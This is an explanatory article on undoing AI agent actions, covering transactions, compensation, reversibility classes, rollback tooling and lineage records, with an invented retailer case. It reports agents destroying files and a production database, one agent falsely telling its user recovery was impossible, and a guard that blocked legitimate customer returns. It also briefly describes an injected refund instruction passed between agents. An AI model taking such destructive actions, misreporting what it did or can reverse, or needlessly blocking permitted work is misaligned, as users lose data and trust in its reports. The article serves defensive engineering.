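# Undoing what an AI agent has done: rollback across databases, queues, payments, deployments, customer messages and memory

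## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools, often many times in one task. With the right tools, it can change a customer's record, publish a message to other programs, refund a card payment, deploy software, send an email or store a note for its own later use. Some of these actions turn out to be mistakes that somebody has to undo. In a text editor, undoing a change restores the earlier text, and nobody else has seen the difference. It is much less clear what undoing means for a refund that has reached the customer's bank or an email that the customer has read. Database researchers were already working on this problem in the early 1980s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

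### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of operations, called tools, and describes the inputs each one takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes what happens next as a loop. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as "cancel order" and an order number. The developer's application runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then makes another request or finishes. (Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search.) A run is one execution of an agent on a task, including all its tool calls.

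By the time the model receives the result of a call, the operation has already happened, so reconsidering cannot prevent it. These results are also the model's only information about the outside world, so its picture of that world can be wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents execute tasks, calls the agent's context and accumulated information its "epistemic state" and the changes it has made outside the "world state", and treats rolling back each one as a separate problem.

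Correcting an agent's context does not reverse its actions, as an incident in Vanlightly's *Remediation* shows. A user asked Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move his files into a new sub-directory. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked for a reversal, the agent's context still listed the files in a directory that did not exist. Clearing that context would have removed the agent's error without restoring any files. In the essay's other case, Replit's agent made the opposite mistake. It deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. An agent's own statement about what it can reverse is therefore poor evidence, whether it says a reversal is possible or impossible.

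Undo functions in agent products may not reverse everything an agent did. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a "rewind" command, but Anthropic warns that it reverses only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, not file changes made by shell commands. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found few systems that could revert a stored fact together with its consequences, and fewer still that could undo an outside effect such as a payment.

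### Before and after the commit

Databases define precisely when a change can still be undone. A transaction combines several steps into one operation that happens completely or not at all. The *Transactions* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob. The bank has to update Alice's balance, Bob's balance and the totals of their two branches. The command BEGIN opens the transaction, and COMMIT closes it. Before COMMIT, no other transaction can see any of the four updates, and ROLLBACK can cancel them all, for example if somebody notices halfway through that Alice's balance has gone negative.

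After COMMIT, the database guarantees that the change will last, even through a crash. The manual explains that a bank needs this guarantee because a crash could otherwise erase the debit for Bob's cash withdrawal just after he walks out of the door.

When a committed change is wrong, only further transactions can alter its effects, according to Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981). If an employer has underpaid someone, for example, the employer runs another transaction that pays the missing sum. Gray called this a compensating transaction and pointed out that accountants had worked that way for centuries. They annotate an error and make a new entry, and never alter the books. Gray classed committing a transaction with dispensing cash from a machine, as something nobody can undo.

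A commit makes a change harder to undo because other transactions may then rely on it. A program can often write the old value back as easily as before, but that may not be enough. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain why in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. If a second transaction has read the new value and acted on it, its results still rest on the wrong figure after the old value is restored. Reversing the second transaction may require reversing a third, and so on without any clear limit. Most databases avoid this cascade by hiding uncommitted values from other transactions, so they can simply discard a change that has not been committed.

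The same three researchers describe a transaction that someone commits "erroneously", meaning that it broke none of the system's rules but facts that came to light later show it should never have gone through. Most of the agent mistakes that matter here fit this description. The action was wrong even though the request was well formed, the agent had permission, and the tool worked.

Agents also tend to commit quickly. By default, PostgreSQL runs in "autocommit" mode, in which each statement is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds (PostgreSQL, *BEGIN*). A tool that sends a single statement has therefore committed the change before the model learns the result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, saw the same behavior in an off-the-shelf tool for SQLite, a small database engine. They had the tool update a record and then issued ROLLBACK. In both of their test cases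 the update had already committed, so there was no open transaction for ROLLBACK to cancel. Two cases with one tool are a small sample, but there is no reason to expect a different result under autocommit.

A developer could instead keep one transaction open for the whole run. The drawback is that an agent's transaction can last for minutes or hours, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes, and it would cover only the one database, so it could not hold back an email. *Cordon* (2026) handles outside effects by staging, which means holding an action back so that someone or something can check or drop it before it takes effect. Staging gives people more time to catch an error, but once *Cordon* releases an effect to the outside, it too has to compensate for any mistake.

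For agents, it helps to define "commit" more broadly than the database command, as the moment a change becomes durable or visible to others. An email commits when it leaves the sender's system, and a message to other programs commits when one of them can read it. In SQL, the language of most databases, ROLLBACK discards an open transaction, but people who run agents usually use "rollback" to mean all the work of undoing the effects of a mistaken action. Most of that work comes after the commit.

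### Five terms for the repair

**Restoration** returns a system to its exact earlier state. For example, an operator who saved a customer's old address before the agent overwrote it can write that address back. Saving the old value in advance is called prior-state capture. Exact restoration also requires that the operator has the authority to write the value back and that no outsider has already seen or acted on the change.

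**Compensation** is a new action that corrects the effects of an earlier one without erasing it. For example, a shop that has refunded a customer by mistake charges the card again, and both entries stay on the customer's statement. Waghmare and Sufi reserve the term for cases where a known further action leads to an equivalent state that the responsible person accepts, at a cost that is limited and knowable. This is stricter than everyday usage, because having a "refund" or "delete" command is not enough by itself.

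Korth and his co-authors give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop, which then has to compensate for the sale. The sale may also have triggered a restocking order to a supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether to cancel the supplier's order, and whether to give a full refund or store credit, depends on the shop's policy and can't be settled by a general rule about databases. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, current guidance for people who build cloud software, also describes compensation as specific to each application and hard to generalise, and warns that the compensation can itself fail.

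**Residue** is whatever remains of the mistake after compensation, such as the part of the fare an airline keeps when a traveller cancels a flight. It can be trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi used an agent's tool to create a certain kind of table in SQLite and then deleted the table, the database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. Residue can also be serious, as when a business loses a customer. Somebody has to judge whether a given residue is acceptable and answer for that judgement.

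A **later write** is a legitimate change that someone else makes after the agent's change and before the rollback. For example, an employee might correct the delivery address on an order that the agent has wrongly cancelled. Later writes make restoration dangerous because it can erase them. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the agent's tool created a table, a second user added a row to it, and the rollback deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared the states before and after would have missed the loss.

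An **idempotency key** is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If a program loses its connection while requesting an $80 refund, it can send the request again with the same key, and the customer receives $80 rather than $160. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, by the payment company Stripe, explains that after a connection breaks, the caller may be unable to tell whether the first request succeeded. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says the company saves the result of the first request under each key and returns that result to any repeat, even if it was an error. The protection can lapse, because Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new.

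Repairs made during a rollback are also requests, so they need idempotency keys to avoid charging or refunding anyone twice if a repair stops halfway and restarts. The key doesn't undo anything itself. *Tracking State Footprints* argues that, for a mistaken payment, the program directing the agent has only an idempotency key and a compensating action to work with.

### An invented example: the retailer's cancelled orders

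This invented example uses round figures to make it easier to follow one mistake through six systems. A retailer assigns an agent to cancel any order delayed by more than 15 days and refund the customer. The agent has a memory store, where it keeps data between runs to read back as context. The entry for this rule contains the wrong limit, 5 days instead of 15.

In 40 minutes the agent cancels 600 orders. It was right to cancel 180 of them, which were more than 15 days late. The other 420 were more than 5 days late but had not passed the 15-day limit, and the retailer should still have delivered them. For each of the 600 orders, the agent also publishes a cancellation event (a short message that other programs, here the warehouse's, read and act on), refunds an $80 card payment and emails the customer. Finally, it deploys a configuration that sets the retailer's threshold to 5 days. Every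 tool call succeeds, and no error message appears.

Staff find the mistake three hours later. By then other people and programs have been at work on the results.

| System | What the agent did | What staff find three hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Cancelled 600 orders, 420 of them wrongly | Employees have edited 50 of the 420 wrong rows |
| Event stream | Published 600 cancellation events | The warehouse has read 300 of the 420 wrong events, and 120 are still waiting; the goods of 40 of the 300 orders have gone to other buyers |
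| Card payments | Refunded $48,000, of which $33,600 wrongly | 60 wrong refunds ($4,800) are still open to cancellation; 360 ($28,800) have settled |
| Email | Wrote to 600 customers | 420 customers have a message about a cancellation that should not have happened |
| Deployment | Set the threshold to 5 days | The wrong threshold is live |
| Memory store | Relied on an entry with the wrong threshold | Three summaries derive from the faulty entry |

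The groups in the table can overlap. One order may have an edited row, a settled refund and goods that now belong to somebody else, while another has none of these. The 180 correct cancellations are in the same tables, streams and mailboxes as the 420 wrong ones, and they should stay as they are.

Undoing the agent's action could mean something different in each system. In the order database, it might mean restoring the old values in the 420 rows, but 50 of those rows now contain somebody's later work. The 120 waiting events are a different problem from the 300 that the warehouse has read, especially for the 40 orders whose goods are gone. If a refund has settled, the retailer has to decide whether to take $80 back from a customer who did nothing wrong. Putting the threshold back to 15 days is simple to describe, but it may not deal with anything that happened while the threshold was 5. Nobody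 can make the 420 customers unread the message they received. If someone corrects the faulty memory entry, they still have to decide what to do about the three summaries and whatever the agent has since done based on them.

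## Why no single undo procedure fits every system

The retailer's staff cannot restore all six systems with one operation, such as loading a saved copy. Exact restoration has requirements that only some of the systems meet, and the others can fall short in different ways. Staff therefore need different repairs for different systems, and sometimes for two records in the same system.

### What exact restoration requires

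Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for rollback. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full earlier state. Whoever performs the rollback must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's intervention. Finally, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Whether an action can be fully undone depends on whether a record of the earlier state exists, whether the operator has permission to restore it, and whether outsiders have seen the change. A problem with just one of these can block or limit the undo. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's phone number and nobody kept a copy. Staff have permission to edit the field and no outsider has noticed the change, but the old number is lost. If an agent removes an employee's access to a project, the log might show exactly which rights the employee had, but only an administrator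 can grant them again. If an agent publishes a confidential price list on the company's website, the operator can restore the earlier page within a minute, but a competitor who has read the list still knows the prices.

Each failure needs its own remedy. Staff could ask the customer for the phone number and ask an administrator to restore the employee's access. For the price list, they can only deal with the consequences, perhaps by changing the prices. Better records would not remove these differences because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an audit log can meet the requirement for a record without meeting either of the others. Whether a change can be undone also depends on who performs the rollback, since an administrator can restore the employee's access directly but the agent cannot.

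The retailer's systems differ in the same way. Staff can restore a wrongly cancelled order if somebody saved the old row. They know the exact amount of every settled refund, but they can't write an old balance back into a customer's bank account. The emails fail the third requirement because outsiders have received them.

No single repair operation gives the right result everywhere. One plan could still usefully cover all of these systems, with instructions to check the requirements and then pick a repair, but it would be a method for choosing between procedures.

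### Later writes are a separate demand

Restoration can do harm even when a system meets all three requirements. The employees who edited 50 of the wrongly cancelled orders are not outsiders, so their edits do not violate the requirement about outside parties. The retailer may also have a complete copy of the old rows and full authority to restore them, but restoring them would still erase the employees' work.

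Waghmare and Sufi's rollback of a new table deleted another user's row, so they treat preserving later work as a separate requirement. A rollback check should confirm that the mistake is gone and, separately, that legitimate later changes remain.

To keep later writes, someone has to remove the effect of one action from the middle of a history and leave the rest.

### Removing one change and keeping what followed

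Korth and his co-authors worked out a theory of this for databases. They call transactions that have read a faulty transaction's results its dependent transactions. To avoid a cascade of reversals, they propose a compensating transaction that removes the faulty transaction's effects but keeps those of the dependent transactions.

A compensation is called "sound" if it leaves the system in the same state it would have reached had the dependent transactions run without the faulty one.

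One of their examples is a sum, shown here with illustrative numbers. A stock count starts at 10. A faulty transaction adds 2, making 12, and then a second transaction adds 5 for a real delivery, making 17. Writing the old value back would return the count to 10 and lose the delivery. Subtracting 2 gives 15, which is what the count would have been if only the delivery had happened.

This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, and the delivery was 5 regardless of the count. It works less well when a dependent transaction makes a decision based on the wrong value. Another of their examples is a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. The airline also counts the requests it has refused, which total 10 so far.

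| Step | Seats reserved | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| A faulty transaction reserves 5 seats | 100 | 10 |
| Another customer asks for 3 seats and the airline refuses | 100 | 11 |
| The compensation releases the 5 seats | 95 | 11 |
| *If the faulty reservation had never happened* | *98* | *10* |

The compensation frees the five seats, but the other customer has still left without the three seats that should have been available. This compensation is not sound by the strict definition, but Korth and his co-authors consider it intuitively acceptable and develop weaker standards for such cases. A compensation may also do more than reverse the original action. In their example, cancelling a reservation lets the airline confirm somebody from the waiting list.

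Plain undo applies only when no other transaction has read the faulty result, so the right procedure for a given change can depend on what other people have done since. Writing an old value back might be correct at nine in the morning but wrong by noon if another transaction has read the faulty value in between.

The theory has acknowledged limits that matter for agents. It excludes actions that cannot be undone, such as dispensing cash or firing a missile. Many transactions in practical systems also don't meet the conditions needed to prove that a compensation comes out right or nearly right. But the theory's basic aim still applies to agents. In the retailer's case, the goods from 40 wrongly cancelled orders have gone to other buyers. Those sales depended on the cancellations, and a repair in the spirit of this theory would let them stand and find other stock for the original customers.

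### Five classes of reversibility

The right repair varies so much that it would help to know which kind an action might need before an agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for this purpose, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act. They also drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer sets of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

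| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify someone | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
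| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and availability | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorisation | 115 (21.5%) |

Of the 203 tools that change something, only 31 are labelled restorable in the draft, and 115 are labelled irreversible. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them. They also lean towards caution, because a tool's basic label reflects its broadest possible effect. Separate rules can assign a lower class to particular inputs, such as a database command that only reads. A tool the system does not recognise counts as R4.

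The classes also assume that the call works as requested. A tool that malfunctions could do a different kind of damage from the one its label describes.

#### Why the standard tool hints cannot express compensation

MCP already lets developers attach hints to a tool about whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something and whether it deals with the outside world. According to the specification, people should not trust these hints unless they trust whoever supplied them.

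Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into the five classes to compare them with their own labels. Read-only tools became R0. Other tools became R4 if they dealt with the outside world. The rest became R3 if they could destroy something and R1 if they could not. They could verify hints for 481 of the 536 tools. The hint-based class matched the label for 363 of these and differed for 118, or about a quarter. It was stricter than the label for 85 tools and more lenient for 33.

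No combination of hints maps to R2, the class for compensable tools. Developers cannot use the hints to record that a repairing action exists, who may carry it out, what it costs or how long it remains available. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison therefore ended up in other classes, 11 in R4 and two in R1. This mapping could put a booking that someone can cancel for a small fee in the same class as a leaked document.

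The differences would affect how often an agent has to stop and ask for approval. If every call from R2 upwards needed approval, switching between hints and labels would change the outcome for 61 tools. Of these, 41 would need approval only if the hints were used, and 20 only if the labels were used. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint and an R4 label, which is the most worrying combination if the label is right.

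The figure of 118 depends partly on the researchers' own translation, but no translation could recover information about compensation that the hints never contained.

#### One operation with different outcomes

A label is also accurate only if the tool always has the same kind of effect. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by closing browser tabs that contained an unfinished draft. They built a form with five kinds of text editor, which differed in what they saved and where, and tried it in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. After closing each tab, they reopened it with the browser's own function and checked what was restored.

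| Editor | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box that saves nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Text box that saves to temporary session storage | Full draft | Nothing |
| Text box that saves every change to the browser's local storage | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box that saves only the first edit | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor that saves nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

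How much of the draft came back also depended on how the user reopened the page. When the researchers opened its address afresh, only the text box that saved every change returned the full draft, and it did so in all three browsers. A Firefox user who had lost a draft from a plain text box could therefore recover all of it or none of it, depending on which menu item they chose.

In terms of the three requirements, the outcome depended on whether a full record of the draft existed and whether the chosen route led to it. Nobody could tell either from the tool's name, "close tab". The provisional label for closing a tab is R3, but neither R3 nor R4 fits a tab that comes back with its text intact.

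The experiment was small, with two short drafts per combination and one repeat of each. The researchers also controlled Safari through its normal desktop interface and ran the other two browsers without a visible window, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. But the point about labels does not depend on what caused the differences, because one operation had several outcomes under conditions an agent could easily meet.

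#### How far to trust the labels

The labels are much weaker evidence than the experiment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited them with the help of AI, and they are still drafts in the registry. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. For 139 of the 148, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. His ratings matched the draft labels on 75 tools, were stricter on 67 and were more lenient on six.

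The ratings matched on half the tools in a sample that deliberately included every tool in the small R1 and R2 classes, where most of the disagreement was. They matched for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. Those two classes make up most of the registry, so the overall match would probably be higher in a sample with the registry's proportions. Nobody has established the correct answers, so the match rate doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

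Of the 31 tools labelled R1, or "restorable", Sufi rated only one as restorable. He put 15 in R2, ten in R3 and five in R4. The paper attributes the disagreements partly to different assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery. These are two of the requirements for exact restoration, and both depend on where and how an organisation uses the tool. Notifications cause a similar problem because the specification classifies a change by its main effect, even if it also triggers an automatic notice, while a reviewer who counts the notice may choose a stricter class.

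The researchers also ran 738 checks of their classification rules, and all of them gave the expected results. Those expected results were derived from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are correct. Someone planning a rollback could use the five classes as a set of questions, but should check any tool's label in their own systems before relying on it.

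### Other ways to classify actions

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions leave the outside world unchanged, a narrower meaning than the word has in "idempotency key". Reversible actions have an exact inverse; for example, deleting a file reverses creating it. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

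The paper uses these definitions to derive what it calls the irreversibility cost principle. When a completed action conflicts with what the user now wants, undoing it costs as much as running its inverse if the action is reversible, and compensating for it has a cost that no algorithm can avoid if the action is compensable. If the action is irreversible, nobody can fully satisfy the new request. A better model or planner would not remove these limits, because they come from the tools. The proof mostly restates the definitions, so the conclusion depends on how accurately each action is classified.

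The definition of "reversible" also fails to account for anything that happens between an action and its inverse. Deleting a file that an agent created is an exact inverse if nobody has edited the file, but not if a colleague has since added a page of notes.

The paper's experiments involve users who change their minds while an agent is working. In one case, the agent has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. One method went back only to the first action that conflicted with the new request, while another undid everything and started again. Over 144 runs of each method with the model DeepSeek-V3, an AI judge gave them similar average scores, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The selective method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the full restart.

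That is a good reason to undo only what conflicts. However, the tools were simulations, and the researchers assigned each tool its class in advance, so the experiments could not test whether a real booking or payment service would behave as expected for its class.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach. Their program looks for a way back before it lets an agent make a change. A person first describes each tool that changes something, using five kinds of relation:

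- Another tool exactly reverses the change.
- The change is reversible as long as a stated condition holds.
- Another tool compensates for the change at some loss, such as a fee.
- The change uses something up for good.
- The change reaches an outside party.

When the agent proposes an action, the program searches these descriptions for a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. A step that exactly reverses a change scores *w*, the describer's confidence in the relation. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 give 0.855. Anything that permanently uses up a resource or reaches an outside party scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if no complete sequence scores at least 0.80.

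Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the retail tasks, the program often blocked returns and exchanges because they involved an outside party, although customers can have good reasons to ask for them. With one model, gpt-oss-120B, the retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. An action that is hard to undo can still be the right one, so reversibility alone is a poor test of whether to allow it.

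The experiment also gives no sign that finding a way to undo a change helped more than refusing to make it. In the airline tasks, no tool exactly reverses another, partly because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. When the researchers allowed only exact inverses, the program refused almost every change, and the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The program never carried out the undo sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked. And if the person describing the tools forgets to mention an irreversible effect, the program may approve the action by mistake.

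The three classifications disagree about sending an email because they use different standards. *Revisable by Design* counts it as compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count a message intended for an outsider as irreversible because nobody can take back what the recipient has learned. Kang and colleagues list email among the outside effects that score 0. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained someone's medical records. Someone planning a rollback therefore has to decide which standard applies to a given email instead of relying on a general label for "send email".

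### When one system controls everything an agent changes

A serious objection is that one undo procedure could work for every action, whatever the action meant, if a single piece of software controlled everything the agent can change. The three requirements are hard to meet when an agent's actions spread across systems with different owners, but that software could save every earlier state, would have the authority to restore it and could keep outsiders from seeing the change. Databases already do this on a small scale, since ROLLBACK discards an uncommitted change to a salary in the same way as one to a street name.

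*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes this a design principle for agent systems: "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." In Fokou's software, the agent can propose actions but cannot carry them out. Before a separate program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, it saves a complete copy of the contents and their metadata. The agent cannot alter this copy, and the user can restore it with a single command.

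According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the security and AI operations company Rubrik released a similar commercial feature, called "rewind", in August 2025. It takes snapshots of systems that Rubrik's software already monitors, and can roll back unwanted changes that agents make to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. That covers much of what many agents do at work. A company whose agents only edit internal documents and settings might need little else.

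The evidence that these tools work is limited. Fokou evaluated how well the software blocks attacks, how often it raises false alarms and how long its checks take, but did not test recovery. IT Brew describes Rubrik's feature without giving any test results. The principle behind the tools is still sound within limits, and it narrows the preceding argument. A general undo is possible when one system fully controls the state and keeps complete copies of it, and nobody else has used the changed state.

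Copies take up space, so systems do not keep them forever. By default, Fokou's software keeps 100 copies and deletes them after 30 days. If an agent overwrote 600 files and the software copied each one first, only the last 100 originals would still be available. An operator would have to raise the limit before the run, since raising it later would not bring back deleted copies.

### Where that control ends

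Both suppliers of a general undo acknowledge that it has limits. Fokou warns that calls to other companies' services, sent emails and published messages may not be reversible, and recommends that a human approve irreversible actions of this kind in advance. Rubrik's general manager of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo, as are actions "outside of your four walls of control".

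The retailer's agent crossed that boundary many times in 40 minutes. A snapshot of the retailer's own systems could restore the configuration and the old order rows. It would not bring back the $28,800 in settled refunds, which is now in customers' accounts at other banks, or remove the 420 emails from customers' mailboxes. Restoring the retailer's payment records to their earlier state could be worse than doing nothing, because its books would then show no refunds while the customers still had the money.

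The company's own order database is also hard to roll back. Restoring all of it from a snapshot would erase the employees' later edits, along with any new orders and corrections that customers and staff made during the next three hours. It would also reopen the 180 orders that the agent was right to cancel. To restore only the 370 wrongly cancelled orders that nobody has edited since, staff need a reliable list of those rows.

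## Finding what the agent changed: what lineage records can and cannot show

The retailer's staff know that the agent cancelled orders it should have kept, but they don't yet know which ones or what else it did in those 40 minutes. They have to work this out from records, some of which won't last.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Closing the program that runs an agent is not enough to stop the agent. Failed tool calls may be waiting for a retry, and the agent may have scheduled a follow-up, such as a second pass over late orders that evening. Either could cancel more orders while staff are still counting the first batch. Restarting the agent from a saved checkpoint is also risky. According to *Always-On Agents*, a restored agent may word its requests slightly differently the second time, so an outside service treats them as new and may repeat a payment or message.

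Staff should also withdraw the agent's credentials, because it may have passed its access to other agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes that an agent delegate work with a temporary token, which lasts 900 seconds in the paper's sample record. A second agent with that token could keep refunding customers for up to 15 minutes after staff stopped the first, unless they revoked the token too. Staff need their own access for the repairs, preferably through a separate account, so that they can tell the repairs from the mistake in the logs.

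Correcting an error too quickly can easily destroy evidence. An employee who finds a limit of 5 days in the memory entry will want to change it to 15 at once, but overwriting the entry without copying it destroys the best proof of why the agent acted as it did. Staff should first copy the entry, its edit history, the three summaries and the tool logs. They should also suspend automatic deletion, since services may discard idempotency keys after a day and snapshot software may keep only a fixed number of copies.

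The agent's context needs the same care, because many agents shorten it when it gets too long. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant that deleted business emails after its software shortened the context and dropped an instruction not to delete. Nobody had an objective way to tell what had been removed from the context. A useful archive therefore holds the full text that the model received for each call. The agent's own account can't replace this archive because it may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said that recovery was impossible.

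Darapaneni and colleagues recommend building some of this into the "circuit breaker", a control that halts an agent when it exceeds a limit or behaves unusually. The breaker should keep the agent's state for investigators and log the time of the halt and the condition that triggered it. Every call in the retailer's case was authorised and succeeded, so the breaker would not have helped in the first 40 minutes unless somebody had set a limit on cancellations.

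### One record for one order

An event log is a dated list of what happened in one system. The retailer's database log might show that a program cancelled order 3172 at 10:14, and the payment provider's log might show an $80 refund at 10:15. Neither log gives the reason, and the two entries may have nothing linking them. A backup records the data at one moment, but not the actions that produced it. Comparing last night's backup with today's order table would show every row that changed, including legitimate changes by customers and employees.

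A lineage record links an action to the data, memories, decisions and permissions that led to it, and to what followed from it. For order 3172, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source data | Order table, read at 10:14: order 3172 is 8 days late |
| Memory read | Entry 17: "Cancel orders delayed by more than 5 days" |
| Decision | Cancel the order and refund the customer; no human approval required |
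| Permission | The agent's account may cancel orders and refund up to $100 |
| Tool call | Cancel order 3172; succeeded at 10:14 |
| Old value | Awaiting stock |
| New value | Cancelled |
| Counterparty | The customer who placed order 3172 |
| Rollback status | Not attempted |

The event, the refund and the email would each have their own record, linked to the same decision. Someone who starts with the refund could then find the cancelled order without matching times and amounts.

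Darapaneni and colleagues set out a fuller version, which they call a decision–action lineage record. Its eight stages are source data, retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision, action, effect and feedback, and each has a minimum set of fields. The inference stage includes the model and prompt versions, and the decision stage records who adopted the decision and whether anyone could have overridden it. The action stage includes the tool, the permission and whether the action is reversible. The effect stage covers the change to the record, the counterparty and the rollback status. The feedback stage includes any memories the agent wrote as a result, which could carry the retailer's mistake into another run.

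The book illustrates this design with short programs and an invented case. It is still a useful checklist, because a missing field is hard to reconstruct afterwards. If nobody recorded the prompt version, staff may not be able to tell whether the agent received the same instructions for the first order as for the last.

### Tracing back to a cause and forward to effects

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes working software that collects such links. The software builds on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. PROV connects pieces of data, the processes that use or produce them, and the people or programs responsible. The software adds types of item specific to AI agents, including prompts, model calls, responses and tool executions. It links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it, and each model call to its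 prompt and response. These records form a graph, a network of linked items that people can search in either direction.

Searching backward leads towards a cause. From cancelled order 3172, an investigator would go to the tool execution that changed it, then to the model call that triggered the execution, the prompt for that call and the memory entry in the prompt. Searching forward from the entry leads to every prompt that included it and everything the agent did as a result. At the retailer, that would be 600 cancellations with their events, refunds and emails, plus the deployment that set the live threshold to 5 days. Customers might report a wrong cancellation but wouldn't report the deployment, so staff might find it only by searching forward.

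The researchers demonstrated the software on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics model predicts the results of different settings for the next layer, and an agent chooses which settings to use. Each choice influences the next, so an error in one layer can affect many later layers. The graph lets a researcher trace a bad result back to the prompt, the inputs and the earlier choices. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

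The graph covers only what the software can capture. A developer marks each tool in the code so that the software records its inputs and outputs, and a separate wrapper records the model calls. An unmarked tool would still work normally, but its actions might be missing from the graph.

When several agents share a task, each handoff also has to preserve the links. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a government complaints office where an attachment contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The instruction passes through several agents' summaries until it looks like an official request. In their proposed record, the third handoff lists the source of the instruction as "retrieved content" and shows that the software refused to pass on the right to make refunds. A reviewer can see where the request came from without reading the agents' transcripts. The developer has to add this label, because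 neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, includes it.

#### What the model received and what it used

A link to a prompt shows what the model received, which may be much more than it used. The prompt for order 3172 could have contained the memory entry, the order data, general instructions and a complaint from the customer. If the complaint included the words "just cancel it", staff could reasonably disagree about the cause.

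Hou and colleagues try to narrow this down by matching each sentence of an agent's output to the passage that most likely supports it. Their software finds the closest match in each input document, then picks the best of these. It compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can recognise a paraphrase. It uses the similarity score as a confidence value and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. In a demonstration, the researchers traced a destructive command to a malicious passage from a web page.

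The software identified the correct type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which of three models wrote them. The test used a small set of answers to ten questions in Chinese, labelled with help from a language model. In longer sessions that combined these questions, average accuracy was between 55% and 63%. The confidence values were also a poor guide to the correct type of source. Even a correct match does not prove influence, because a sentence may resemble a passage that had no effect on it. To test whether the memory entry caused a decision, staff could give the same model the same prompt with a limit of 15 days and see whether it still cancels the order. They should disconnect the tools first and repeat the test several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

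### Missing and spurious links

A lineage record can have missing links, which leave out real effects of the agent's mistake, or spurious links, which add things the mistake did not affect.

The tests by Hou and colleagues produced both. They also tried a simpler method that compares each output sentence with every input sentence. Because a web page might contain thousands of sentences and the user's prompt only two or three, the best match often came from the web page by chance. These false links reduced accuracy to between 41% and 57%. In another test, the software had to detect when an agent had stopped using a document. It never flagged the wrong document, but it found only 30% of the cases. In seven of ten sessions, it had attributed the output to the user's question instead of the document from the start, so it had no link to follow.

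For the retailer, a missing link means that an order stays cancelled and nobody looks at it again until the customer complains. A false link can lead staff to undo something legitimate. If a customer cancelled their own order but the record attributes the cancellation to the agent, a repair could reopen the order, charge the customer $80 and send them goods they no longer want.

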